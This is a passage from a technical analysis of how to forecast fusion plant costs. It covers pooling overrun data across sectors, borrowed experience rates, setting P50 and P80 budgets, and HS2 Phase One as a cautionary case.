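But with equal weights, the result depends on how the forecaster divides the sectors. Three of the five Swiss groups are nuclear, so nuclear projects get three-fifths of the weight. Merging the two kinds of store into one sector and the two kinds of mine into another leaves three sectors, and the uplifts become 44% at P50 and 169% at P80. Similarly, splitting fission into its three reactor types would count it three times in a fusion forecast. The forecaster should set the sector boundaries before looking at the overruns.

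### Five sectors can't fix t

The value of 0.22 is very uncertain. A median from 11 projects has a standard error of about

1.25 × 0.70 ÷ √11 ≈ 0.27,

which is larger than the differences between sectors that it is supposed to reveal. Five groups with identical true medians could easily produce a spread of 0.22 by luck alone.

Statisticians normally subtract this sampling noise, and the estimate of t depends on the method they use. The simplest method subtracts the average sampling variance (0.051) from the observed variance of the medians (0.048). The result is slightly negative, so t is set to zero. The DerSimonian–Laird method, common in medicine, gives more weight to the more precise medians and yields a t of 0.16.

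An estimate of zero for t doesn't mean that sectors are alike. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) notes that such estimates often come out as zero when there are few groups. Gelman points out that the data in a hierarchical model can never rule out zero, and that with few groups they can't rule out large values either. In his example of experiments on coaching for a school test, data from eight schools limited t to a believable range, but data from three left open values far too high to be realistic. He advises supplying outside information about t when there are fewer than about five groups, which is usually the case for fusion forecasters, who borrow from about four sectors.

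The outside information enters as a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value of t is before anyone looks at the data. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) warns that with few groups the exact choice of prior may be crucial, because there is too little data to outweigh it. For medical trials, *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) suggests a half-normal prior (the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero) with a scale of 0.5, which puts half the probability below 0.34, or a scale of 1.0 if very large differences seem possible.

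Other overrun records point to a similar value. Budzier's average overruns for seven types of project, from solar farms to the Olympic Games, have a spread of 0.34 on the log scale. These are averages rather than medians, but they cover a much wider range of projects than the Swiss groups do.

To choose t by judgement, it helps to consider how far apart the typical cost ratios of two sectors could reasonably be. In 95% of sector pairs, these ratios would differ by no more than the factor in the second column below.

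| t | Largest usual factor between two sectors | P80 uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 154% |
| 0.22 | 1.8 | 162% |
| 0.34 | 2.6 | 174% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 197% |
| 1.0 | 16 | 319% |

The P50 is 40% in every row. A value of 1.0 is hard to defend, because no two sectors with good records have typical cost ratios that differ by anywhere near a factor of 16. Values from 0.3 to 0.5 seem reasonable for a fusion plant. A careful forecaster would publish the P80 for both ends of that range.

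The raw data on delays can be misleading. The five Swiss groups have median delays between 40% and 50%, which gives a t of only 0.04, far less than sampling noise alone would normally produce. With that value, the P80 for delay is 110%. Budzier's seven project types have average delays from 0% to 65% and a spread of 0.18, which would raise the P80 to 118%.

Inconsistent baselines make the forecast too wide by adding differences between sectors that aren't real. Higgins and colleagues distinguish real diversity from bias in how studies were done, and say that the two are often hard to tell apart. A forecaster should correct the baselines before widening the forecast for differences between sectors.

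Some methods allow for the uncertainty in t by replacing the bell curve with a wider one, the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. For the Swiss groups, the 95% range for a new sector's typical project then runs from 35% under its estimate to three times its estimate, compared with 13% under to 2.25 times with an ordinary bell curve. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes this correction as ad hoc.

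The correction isn't dependable for a single forecast either. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated thousands of data sets and found that it often failed to reach 95% coverage even on average. The best method they tested did average 95%, but with five groups and large differences between them, about 60% of its ranges covered more than 99% of the true distribution, and a few covered only 20% to 60%. A forecaster with five sectors gets only one range and can't tell how much of the true distribution it covers.

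### Overruns beyond the bell curve

The calculation so far assumes that overruns are log-normal, meaning they follow a bell curve on a log scale. The Swiss pool allows a test of this assumption because Budzier and colleagues published more of its distribution than the P50 and P80. A log-normal curve fitted to those two points gives a P95 uplift of 432%, compared with the actual 427%. The assumption therefore works well for the budgets that funders normally consider.

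The fitted curve understates the risk of very large overruns. The worst project in the pool overran by 1,900%, but under the curve, a class of 216 projects would have only about a one in 22 chance of containing an overrun that large. The curve also gives an average overrun of 114%, compared with the actual 134%.

Extreme cost overruns are a much bigger problem in some sectors than in others. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) found that IT overruns follow a power law, so extreme overruns become rarer with size far more slowly than under a log-normal curve. *The uniqueness of IT cost risk* compared 23 types of project and found that only IT had a tail so heavy that the theoretical average is infinite. In practice, the average overrun keeps growing as analysts add projects, because they eventually find a worse overrun than any before.

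The same comparison undermines another assumption in the variance formula, that s is the same in every sector. A new technology's typical overrun could be ordinary while its tail is unusually heavy. More complete models let s vary between sectors too, but estimating how much it varies requires data from even more sectors. The problem is modest for a P80, but a funder who could be ruined by the worst case shouldn't rely on the log-normal curve at all.

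### Whether a new technology is a random draw

Treating fusion as a new draw requires exchangeability, the judgement that nobody could say in advance which sectors will overrun more. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) reports that many classically trained statisticians see the appeal of hierarchical models but can't accept this assumption. It adds that decades ago, statisticians considered pooling data a big step that needed a strong reason.

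A rough test of the assumption is to leave out each of Budzier's seven project types in turn, calculate the centre and t from the other six, and see whether the omitted type's average overrun falls within the model's 80% range (using the wider t-distribution). For nuclear power, the other six give a range from −14% to 158%, and the actual average was 120%. Five of the seven types fall within their ranges, close to the 5.6 that a correct model would average. Solar power is below its range and the Olympic Games are above theirs. The centres are no better than the earlier single-figure forecasts from the same data. The ranges seem wide enough to allow for the error, but seven sectors are too few to confirm this.

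The test also treats each missing sector as if nobody knew anything about it, but forecasters already know some features of a fusion plant, such as its untried components. If these features raise overruns, fusion belongs in the upper part of the distribution and is not a random draw from it. Higgins and colleagues say that exchangeability is inappropriate when a known feature is believed to matter. The remedy is to account for that feature first and treat only the remaining variation as random.

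For a fusion plant, that means raising the centre as well as widening the range. If a forecaster decides that novelty adds 0.2 to the log ratio, every cost in the forecast is multiplied by 1.22. In the Swiss example with t at 0.22, the P50 uplift rises from 40% to 71% and the P80 from 162% to 220%. Raising t from 0.22 to 0.5 would change the P80 by less. No source sector has good enough data to show whether 0.2 is the right amount.

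## Borrowing rates of cost decline from other technologies

An overrun forecast covers only the first plant. Whether later plants become cheap depends on the experience rate, the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time the total built doubles. Fusion has no record of cost declines either, so forecasters have to assume a rate or borrow one from another technology.

Tang, Noll, Panda and Schmidt borrowed a rate of cost decline for fusion in a 2026 article in *Nature Energy*. They rated magnetic and laser fusion on unit size, design complexity and need for customisation, then used technologies with known rates to infer that the cost of fusion plants would fall by 2% to 8% per doubling. Earlier projections had assumed 8% to 20%. The IET, a British engineering institution, quotes Tang as calling the study the first to give fusion an evidence-based range of experience rates.

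### What a few percentage points do

The formula is short:

cost after d doublings = first cost × (1 − rate)^d.

The second plant is the first doubling, the fourth plant the second, and the eighth plant the third.

| Experience rate | Doublings to halve the cost | Plants built by then | Cost of 10th plant (first = 100) | Cost of 100th plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 21 billion | 94 | 87 |
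| 8% | 8 | 320 | 76 | 57 |
| 20% | 3 | 9 | 48 | 23 |

At 2%, the low end of the new range, the cost never halves in practice, and at 8%, the high end, it halves only after hundreds of plants. The lowest rate in the old range was also 8%.

An overrun on the first plant raises the cost from which later declines start. Suppose a £5 billion plant overruns by 120%, the average for fission reactors, and costs £11 billion. The cost per plant would fall back to £5 billion after about 12 plants at an experience rate of 20%, but only after about 700 at 8%. This assumes that the whole overrun carries over to the second plant. Some of it probably won't, because a builder who has already ruined and remade a difficult component shouldn't have to do so again. A forecaster who removes such one-off costs from the starting point should use a rate that doesn't already include that saving.

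The forecast also depends on whose plants count towards a doubling. If four companies each build four plants and all learn from one another, the industry has gone through four doublings, and costs fall by 28% at a rate of 8% per doubling. If they learn only from their own plants, each has gone through two doublings, and costs fall by 15%. Physics World's *Researchers propose ‘economic Q’ metric for judging fusion power plant viability* mentions an industry survey of 65 private fusion companies. Many of these companies have different designs, so a worldwide count of plants would probably overstate how much any one builder has learned.

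### Why the characteristics should matter

Schmidt explains part of the reasoning in *Technologie-differenzierte Innovationspolitik*, a submission to the German parliament. Design complexity, as Schmidt describes it, depends on how many components a technology has and how strongly they affect one another. In a highly complex design, changing one component forces changes in several others, and engineers can't always predict which ones. For example, improving a magnet may require a new blanket. Customisation also slows learning, because builders who must adapt a plant to each climate or set of regulations never build quite the same plant twice.

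Smaller units give builders more practice. A country that wants 1,000 megawatts can build one large plant or twenty plants of 50 megawatts, and by the twentieth small plant the number built has doubled more than four times.

Schmidt rates the design complexity of fusion plants as very high and expects most of their components to be unsuitable for integrated mass production. Both suggest low experience rates. But Schmidt also rates the need for adaptation as fairly low, which suggests a somewhat higher rate. That rating is open to question because fusion has little regulation so far, and countries that write separate rules for it may end up requiring different designs.

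### The rates hidden in earlier cost studies

Older fusion studies often give a cost for a first plant or a tenth plant without discussing the rate of cost decline between them. Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026) calculated these rates in *Too cheap to meter?*, using 56 studies published between 1975 and 2024. For magnetic fusion, the average construction cost fell 52%, from $12,592 per kilowatt for a first plant to $6,086 for a tenth. Going from one plant to ten is 3.3 doublings of the number built, so the cost fell about 20% per doubling. Their simulation, which repeatedly paired a first-plant cost with a tenth-plant cost, gave an average rate of 19.5% per doubling for magnetic fusion and 30% for laser and other inertial fusion.

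The 30% rate for inertial fusion is weakly supported because the researchers had no first-plant cost estimates for it. They used the estimates for magnetic fusion and added 30% to account for inertial fusion's lower maturity. Without that addition, the typical costs in their model imply a rate of about 25%. The rate for magnetic fusion has a similar problem, because the first-plant data include two outliers, ITER and a Chinese test reactor. These expensive research machines raise the first-plant cost and make the later decline look steeper.

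These rates show what earlier researchers expected, and they support the complaint by Tang and colleagues that those expectations were high. (Böhnlein and colleagues write that Tang and colleagues consider 8% to 20% feasible, but that is the range of earlier assumptions that Tang and colleagues dispute.) The rates can't show that the expectations were wrong. The evidence for that comes from other technologies, such as fission. Böhnlein and colleagues report fission rates of 2% to 15%, depending on the country and the design, and some negative rates.

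A negative rate means that costs rise with experience, as they did for American reactors, whose rate was below −100%. The rate for fusion could therefore be lower than the low end of its range, so a cautious forecaster would also calculate the cost of later plants at a rate of zero.

Some recent projections are still optimistic. In *The Economics of Fusion Energy*, Killeen (2026) projects that the median cost of electricity will fall from $313 per megawatt-hour for a first plant to $45 for later ones. Experience alone would produce that fall after about 400 plants at an experience rate of 20%, and after about ten million at 8%. Cheaper financing and more reliable operation could also contribute. Böhnlein and colleagues found that cutting the cost of capital from 7% to 5% or 3% lowered the cost of fusion electricity by 19% to 38%. At an experience rate of 8%, an equal fall in construction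 cost would take between two and six doublings in the number of plants. But investors are unlikely to offer the lower rates until several plants have worked.

### Matching by characteristics and pooling by sector

Unlike pooling whole sectors, matching by characteristics requires the forecaster to state why a technology is comparable. If someone objects that a gas turbine is a poor guide to a fusion plant, the two sides can compare component counts and customisation needs, then calculate how much a different rating would change the result. The method can also give fusion a rate that differs from any single sector's. A forecaster who borrowed from fission alone would have to accept fission's range of 2% to 15%, along with its negative rates.

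The ratings still involve opinion, as do the similarity scores that forecasters use to weight past overruns. Böhnlein and colleagues describe the fusion study as an expert survey. But raters can practise on technologies with known experience rates, and analysts can check whether technologies with high complexity scores had slow cost declines.

The main weakness is the small number of cases. Thousands of solar farms and wind turbines provide only two experience rates, one for each technology. Suppose an analyst has 12 technologies, fits a line that predicts the rate from a single complexity score, and finds that the actual rates typically miss the line by five percentage points. For a technology near the complex end of the scale, the 80% range is then about eight points either way, so a central estimate of 5% would come with a range from −3% to 13%. A narrower range might be right for the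 average rate of technologies that complex, but fusion is a single technology, and its rate could be well above or below that average.

With so few cases, analysts also struggle to separate the effects of these characteristics, because large units tend to be complex and to need work on site. A dozen technologies in which size and complexity rise together can't show which one slows the decline in cost. If size does, costs should fall faster for a smaller fusion plant, but if complexity does, shrinking the plant while keeping all its systems won't help much.

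Analysts also choose the list of characteristics. In the submission to parliament, Schmidt uses manufacturing complexity (the number of production steps and how strongly they interact) where the fusion study uses unit size. He expects manufacturing complexity to lower costs because it goes with mass production. An analyst who tried several lists and kept the one with the best fit would make the link look stronger than it is. Analysts should therefore choose the list before they see the results, as they should with a rule for choosing past projects.

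### The same method for direct air capture

Two years before the fusion study, Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2024) applied a version of the method to direct air capture, which uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air. In *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture*, they gave each component its own experience rate, borrowed from mature technologies with similar design complexity and customisation needs.

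They projected the net cost of removing a tonne of carbon dioxide, including transport and storage, once the industry can capture a billion tonnes a year.

| Type of direct air capture | Central projection | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid solvent | $341 | $226–$544 |
| Solid sorbent | $374 | $281–$579 |
| Calcium oxide exposed to air | $371 | $230–$835 |

The second and third types have almost the same central cost, but the third has a much wider range, so a funder who saw only the central figures would miss most of the difference between them.

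Sievert and colleagues also tested the method on past data before using it, which most users of mixed reference classes have not done. However, Schmidt worked on both studies, so the second use doesn't show that an unrelated team would get similar results. It will also be a long time before anyone can compare the projections with an industry of that size.

*The Potential and Cost of Carbon Dioxide Removal Using Direct Air Capture* reports that Sievert and colleagues used rates of cost decline from 3% to 27% for individual components. The later study also combined component rates but chose moderate ones, which gave 9.7% for the whole system. It generally assigned higher rates to modular components and to those based on new science. By that reasoning, a fusion plant's magnets might become cheaper quickly even if the whole plant did not.

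The main coils of the NCSX experiment provide some support. If the labour per coil fell from 7,000 hours for the first to 1,000 for the eighteenth, it fell by about 37% with each doubling of the number of coils made. This rate covers only labour on one component in one project, but it is far higher than any that Tang and colleagues infer for whole plants.

Both rates could be right, because a fusion plant also contains turbines, cranes and concrete. These have already been produced in such quantities that a few fusion plants would barely add to the total. Suppose these ordinary parts make up half of the first plant's cost and stay at that cost, while the cost of the new parts falls by 20% per doubling. The tenth plant then costs 26% less than the first, which corresponds to an overall rate of about 9% per doubling. The overall rate falls with each further doubling, because the new parts make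 up a shrinking share of the total cost. With these assumptions, every plant would cost at least half as much as the first.

### Objections from the industry

Two company leaders rejected the fusion study's conclusions, according to C3's *Zap Energy*, which summarises an article in RealClearEnergy. Bob Mumgaard, who runs Commonwealth Fusion Systems, said the authors had no ties to fusion and had never spoken to industry leaders. Anthony Pancotti, co-founder of Helion, said fusion could "absolutely" be affordable.

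Mumgaard's objection would matter most if the ratings relied on outdated designs. An expert survey can include company engineers without including a chief executive, and outsiders have less reason than company founders to be optimistic. Commonwealth could respond more usefully by saying which rating is wrong and publishing enough of its design for others to check.

Pancotti has a better case for an exception, since the study rated magnetic and laser fusion, and Helion's pulsed machine is neither. The machine is also small. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* reports that the company is building a 50-megawatt plant to supply Microsoft by 2029. Another company, TAE, argued in Fortune's *Nuclear fusion has been a pipe dream for decades* (2022) that its machines would be easier to manufacture centrally. It expected its first electricity to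 cost more than power from natural gas but less than fission power.

Factory production is the most serious objection, partly because it is consistent with the method. Unit size is one of the three characteristics, so a smaller plant that is otherwise the same should get a higher experience rate. But small plants usually cost more per megawatt. *Extrapolating Costs to Commercial Fusion Power Plants*, from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, looks for the best compromise between the savings from larger plants and the savings from building more of them.

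As a rough calculation, suppose construction cost rises with output to the power of 0.6, a common rule of thumb for process plants. Twenty 50-megawatt plants would then cost 3.3 times as much as one 1,000-megawatt plant. To match the first large plant's cost per megawatt, a builder of small plants would have to build about 40 of them at a learning rate of 20%, or about 21,000 at 8%. The factory argument therefore works only if small plants have a much higher learning rate than the study's estimate for fusion, or if they avoid most of the usual cost penalty for being small.

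Published estimates offer little support for the second possibility. Böhnlein and colleagues estimate that electricity from a tenth plant would cost an average of $144 per megawatt-hour for magneto-inertial machines, which include many of the supposedly simpler designs, and $115 for magnetic fusion. But the construction costs behind the $144 figure come from only two data points, so the estimate is only weak evidence against the companies.

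Some fusion researchers would rather judge each design on its own economics. Andrew Lo and Dennis Whyte of MIT propose an "economic Q", the ratio of the capital a plant earns to the capital it uses up, calculated from ten scientific, engineering and financial parameters. According to Physics World, Whyte says the parameters do not depend on reactor size. This would help a company compare two designs, but construction cost is one of the inputs, so estimating the economic Q of a tenth plant still requires assuming an experience rate.

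Schmidt doubts that mass production suits most fusion components and recommends assessing every candidate for clean, flexible power by the same characteristics before giving fusion a larger share of research money. Tang's conclusion is milder. In The Straits Times' *Fusion is no longer science fiction, but affordable fusion might be* (2026), Tang argues that investing in fusion makes sense as development research but not as a decision about what to buy in 2040.

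The costs of the first eight plants of one design would resolve part of the dispute. The eighth plant would cost 6% less than the first if costs fell by 2% with each doubling of the number built, 22% less if they fell by 8%, and 49% less if they fell by 20%. Differences in sites, wages and contracts could easily hide the gap between the 2% and 8% rates, but would be less likely to hide a fall of almost half.

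## Setting a budget from the forecast and checking it later

A funder has to set the first plant's budget long before anyone knows how quickly later plants will get cheaper. The planners have usually added their own allowances before the budget is set, so the funder needs to know how much of the uplift borrowed from other sectors to add.

### From base estimate to budget

British planners can follow the steps in the Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Cost Estimating Guidance* (2021). They start with a base estimate, the most likely cost of each component. They then add an allowance for uncertainty, which covers unfinished design decisions and poor data, such as a missing ground survey, and another for risks, meaning events that may never happen. The total, called the anticipated final cost, should be a P50.

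For projects as large as STEP, Nawal and colleagues then add the reference class correction for remaining optimism bias. (The guidance itself discusses optimism bias under uncertainty and recommends checking estimates against benchmarks.)

The authority has since become part of the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), but the 2021 guidance was still the published version in May 2026. Newer guides, such as NISTA's *Intelligent client function* (2026), cover other subjects.

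Planners have to calculate the P50 (median) cost of all the risks together. Suppose a plant faces ten independent risks, each with a 30% chance of costing £100 million. The median cost of each risk is zero, because it probably won't happen, so adding up the ten medians gives no allowance, even though the median of the total cost is £300 million.

The next example shows how a borrowed uplift fits in. A fusion plant has a base estimate of £5 billion, and its planners allow £0.5 billion for uncertainty and £1 billion for risks. They borrow a class whose overruns, measured against base estimates, give uplifts of 60% at P50 and 190% at P80. (The nuclear projects and mines in the Swiss study give roughly these figures as a single pool.)

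| Layer | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base estimate | £5.0bn | £5.0bn |
| Uncertainty | £0.5bn | £5.5bn |
| Costed risks | £1.0bn | £6.5bn |
| Correction for remaining optimism, up to the class P50 | £1.5bn | £8.0bn |
| Reserve, up to the class P80 | £6.5bn | £14.5bn |

Adding the full 60% to the £6.5 billion total would give £10.4 billion, which is £2.4 billion too much, because the 60% already covers the kinds of problem for which the planners set aside £1.5 billion. The correct addition is

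(1 + class uplift) ÷ (1 + planners' allowances) − 1 = 1.6 ÷ 1.3 − 1 ≈ 23%.

The formula gives a negative result when the planners have allowed for more than the typical project needed. If the class uplift were only 20%, it would give −8%. Keeping the planners' figure is safer than cutting it, because they may know of a risk that few projects in the class faced.

### P50, P80 and who pays the difference

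In the example, the gap between the P50 and P80 budgets is larger than the base estimate, and someone has to be ready to pay it. Under the British guidance, the project team, the department and the Treasury each hold contingency in proportion to their ability to deal with the risks. For example, a project team can deal with a late delivery of steel, but not with a new fusion law. Without this reserve, a plant with a P50 budget has an even chance of needing money that nobody has promised. If it does, the funder must find more money, accept a smaller plant or cancel the project.

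A rule from inventory planning helps choose the percentile. If being £1 short does four times as much harm as leaving £1 unused, the best budget is the P80, because 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%. The P50 is best only if the two do equal harm. A shortage at a half-built fusion plant can leave crews idle and lead to renegotiated contracts, so a single plant probably needs at least a P80.

Even a funder with many projects can't safely rely on P50 budgets, because when overruns are skewed, the savings on some projects are too small to cover the overruns on others. Going by past overruns, ten pressurised water reactors with base estimates of £1 billion each would have P50 budgets totalling £14.7 billion but an average total cost of £19.5 billion. The funder therefore needs to budget for the average overrun or hold the £4.8 billion difference centrally.

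A generous budget also has a drawback, because a team that knows the money is there may spend it. One answer, which the British government tried with HS2, is to give the team a low target and keep the rest of the money elsewhere.

### HS2 Phase One

In 2020, the UK government committed to building Phase One of HS2, a high-speed railway now under construction between London and Birmingham. According to the Department for Transport's *Full Business Case HS2 Phase One*, officials relied mainly on a reference class forecast, which Oxford Global Projects prepared from 526 projects. They also looked at standard optimism uplifts and a simulation of identified risks.

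| Level | Uplift on remaining costs | Total (2019 prices) | Who controlled the added money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | None | £35bn | – |
| Target cost (P50) | 18% | £40bn | HS2 Ltd, the public company building the line |
| Total funding (P75) | 37% | £45bn | The department and the Treasury |

The uplifts applied only to money not yet spent. Uplifts of 18% and 37% come to £5 billion and £10 billion respectively if about £27.5 billion remained, so HS2 Ltd had probably already spent around £7.5 billion.

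The latest official estimate is far higher. Alexander (2026), in *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament*, puts the cost at £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion, which combines cash already spent with future costs in 2025 prices. The Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026) still used the upper figure in September. In 2019 prices the range is £70.9 billion to £82.2 billion, or 58% to 83% more than the total funding. (The £125 billion that Brown and colleagues quote for HS2 was for a much longer network, most of which the government later cancelled.)

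The overrun is roughly 130% to 170% of the £27.5 billion that remained in 2020, compared with uplifts of 18% and 37%. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) describes the new estimate as highly uncertain, and HS2 Ltd does not expect a firm baseline until spring 2027.

As with the Edinburgh tram, going over budget doesn't by itself count against the forecast, but the size of the overrun does. On a log-normal curve through the two uplifts, the chance of an overrun of 130% or more is about one in 800. The true chance is higher, because large overruns are more common among railways than this curve predicts. The curve puts 2% of projects above an overrun of 85%, but 10% of the railways in Budzier's data were above it. Even so, an overrun of 130% should have been rare.

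### A large class and a low starting estimate

Stewart, in *Major Transport Governance and Assurance Review*, blames the choice of percentiles, calling P50 optimistic for the target and P75 optimistic for the total funding, and suggests P70 and P95 instead. Stewart also thinks an unrealistic target does harm during construction, because managers stop taking it seriously and the pressure to control costs disappears.

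Budgeting at a higher percentile would have helped, but not nearly enough. The P95 uplift on the same log-normal curve is about 70%, which gives total funding of £54 billion. The P90 uplift of 68% from the older rail class used for the Edinburgh tram gives almost the same amount. Either budget would have been about £17 billion below the low end of the new range.

Budzier (2026), in *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable*, argues that the main problem was the base estimate, which immature designs, long lists of exclusions and hopeful assumptions had pushed down. No percentage added to it would have fixed the problem. Budzier's firm made the forecast, which gives Budzier an interest in blaming the estimate, but Stewart supports the point, reporting that planners drove the baseline costs in the main construction contracts down to what seemed affordable.

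HS2 Ltd's own breakdown, which the National Audit Office published without auditing, supports the same conclusion. Excluding inflation, about half of the cost increase came from underestimating the work, a third from inefficient delivery and a sixth from necessary work that the original scope had missed.

But a reference class is meant to correct low estimates. If HS2's estimate was too low to correct, as Budzier's defence implies, either its planners had pushed it down more than planners did on most of the 526 projects in the class, or the class was a poor match. Outsiders can't tell which, because the financial case describes the class only as "a customised data set of 526 projects".

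A small sample can't be the explanation, because with 526 projects chance alone would move the P50 uplift by only about three percentage points either way. HS2's reference class was also twice the size of STEP's, and builders have far more experience with railways than with fusion plants. A fusion forecaster can therefore face both HS2's problem of a squeezed base estimate and doubt about whether the source sectors are relevant at all.

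The budget also left out excessive inflation, changes in government policy and major geopolitical events. A project team's target can reasonably exclude these, since the team can't control them, but the funder still has to pay for them. HS2 Ltd compares the original funding in 2019 prices with its current ambition of £93.2 billion and attributes 34% of the increase to inflation.

### Does the method improve forecasts?

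Oxford Global Projects' *Rail Needs’ Assessment Reference Class Forecast* (2020) cautions that such forecasts "do not guarantee accuracy, just most accurate forecasts". The evidence that they are the most accurate is thin. Batselier and Vanhoucke's comparison covered a single construction project, and Servranckx and colleagues found only small gains. Neither study tested a mixed reference class for a technology without finished projects.

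Britain has used reference classes for two decades, but the Institute for Government's *HS2* concludes it is unclear how much the official guidance has improved cost estimates. Comparing overruns before and after the guidance wouldn't answer this. If a government adds 40% to every estimate, overruns measured from the new budgets will fall even if every project costs the same as it would have without the uplift. The budgets would be more realistic, but the smaller overruns wouldn't show whether 40% was the right uplift.

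Counting how many projects exceed their budgets is a better check, but it needs many projects. If 20 projects have P80 budgets, about four should go over. If the budgets are set correctly, the chance that eight or more go over is only 3%. But if the true risk of going over were 40%, double what it should be, that chance would still be only 58%.

Forecasters will wait a long time for 20 finished fusion plants to check their forecasts against. They could start checking sooner by publishing P50 and P80 forecasts for fusion test facilities, such as those planned for STEP's site at West Burton, which should be finished years before the STEP plant.

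### Updating the forecast

Under the British guidance, planners review the estimate before each stage gate (the point at which a project needs approval to continue) and explain what has changed since the last review. If the scope changes substantially, they should set a new baseline instead of relying on the old range to cover the change.

HS2 had no official update to its baseline between 2020 and Stewart's 2025 review, although unofficial and disputed ranges existed. The figures below are in 2019 prices.

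| Date | Estimate from | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Department for Transport | £35bn–£45bn |
| November 2023 | Department for Transport | £45bn–£54bn |
| November 2023 | HS2 Ltd | £49bn–£57bn |
| June 2024 | HS2 Ltd (interim) | £54bn–£66bn |
| May 2026 | Department for Transport and HS2 Ltd | £70.9bn–£82.2bn |

The latest range lies entirely above every earlier one. Revisions to an unbiased forecast should roughly cancel out over time. After several increases in a row, a forecaster should raise the next estimate by more than the latest problems seem to require, and widen the range.

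A forecaster who updates by applying the old uplift to the unspent budget can also shrink the contingency while the project is running over. Suppose a £10 billion plan has an uplift of 40%, for a forecast of £14 billion. The team spends £5 billion but completes only the work that should have cost £3 billion. Work with a planned cost of £7 billion remains, so applying the uplift to that work and adding the £5 billion already spent gives a new forecast of £14.8 billion. Applying the uplift to the £5 billion unspent instead gives £12 billion, which is lower than the original forecast even though the project is over budget. If the remaining work runs over as badly as the finished work, the total will be £16.7 billion.

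As results come in, the project's own record should gradually replace the borrowed one, and the partial pooling formula can handle this too. Suppose the first major components of the £5 billion fusion plant from the budget example cost 2.2 times their estimates. The weight on that result depends on how well the cost of finished work predicts the final cost. The table puts the likely error of that prediction at 0.5 on the log scale early in construction and 0.2 near the end.

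| Stage | Weight on the project's own record | P50 | P80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | 0% | £8.0bn | £14.5bn |
| Early construction | 67% | £9.9bn | £13.9bn |
| Late construction | 93% | £10.7bn | £12.6bn |

The P50 rises because the plant is doing worse than the typical project in the class, while the P80 falls because less remains uncertain. A funder who set aside the full P80 at the start would not need to find more money.

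Finished work helps predict the remaining work only if the two are similar. Pouring concrete on time is little evidence that a blanket will breed enough fuel. Alexander reports that HS2 reached six construction milestones ahead of schedule in a single year, but that planners had underestimated the time for testing and commissioning by three years. For a fusion plant, the useful milestones are results such as a full-size magnet reaching its design field or a blanket module surviving a long test. Until the team has assembled and run the whole plant, the forecast for assembly and commissioning should keep using borrowed data.

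### Why STEP published ranges and no total

At the end of STEP's concept design, the cost team reported ranges for individual items but no total for the programme. Nawal and colleagues explain that some uncertainties had grown as engineers learned more about the design. The team could give low and high values for an item but couldn't tell how likely the values in between were, so it couldn't calculate a P80 or P90.

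For design decisions, the team compared the costs of alternatives instead. This is sensible because errors that affect both designs largely cancel out. If two layouts use the same magnets, the team can tell which layout is cheaper without knowing what the magnets will cost. But the comparison doesn't help a minister decide whether to pay for either layout.

Stewart recommends ranges for early estimates because the public and officials fixate on a single figure. A range also needs a probability, or nobody can check it later. Alexander gives no probability for HS2's new range, and the British guidance defines the range around the anticipated final cost as a percentage of that cost rather than by probability. A fusion team that can't yet justify a P80 from its own design could still publish a P80 from each source sector, with the list of projects used to calculate it.

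### Questions for a reviewer

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Which projects are in the class, and who chose them? | A number of projects without a list |
| Has anyone outside the team checked the base estimate? | No, and it fell shortly before approval |
| Do the class and the new estimate come from the same stage of design and treat contingency in the same way? | The full uplift comes on top of the planners' own allowances |
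| What are the P50 and P80 for each source sector alone, and with equal weights? | Only a single pooled figure exists |
| How does the forecast allow for fusion having a typical overrun of its own? | The P80 is simply that of the pool |
| What evidence supports each reduction in the uplift? | The team's experience or its list of risks |
| Which costs does the budget exclude, and who will pay them? | Inflation and policy changes, with no named payer |
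| Who holds the money between the P50 and the P80, and who can release it? | Nobody, or the project team alone |
| What result would raise the forecast, and when will the team know it? | The first real test comes after most of the money has gone |
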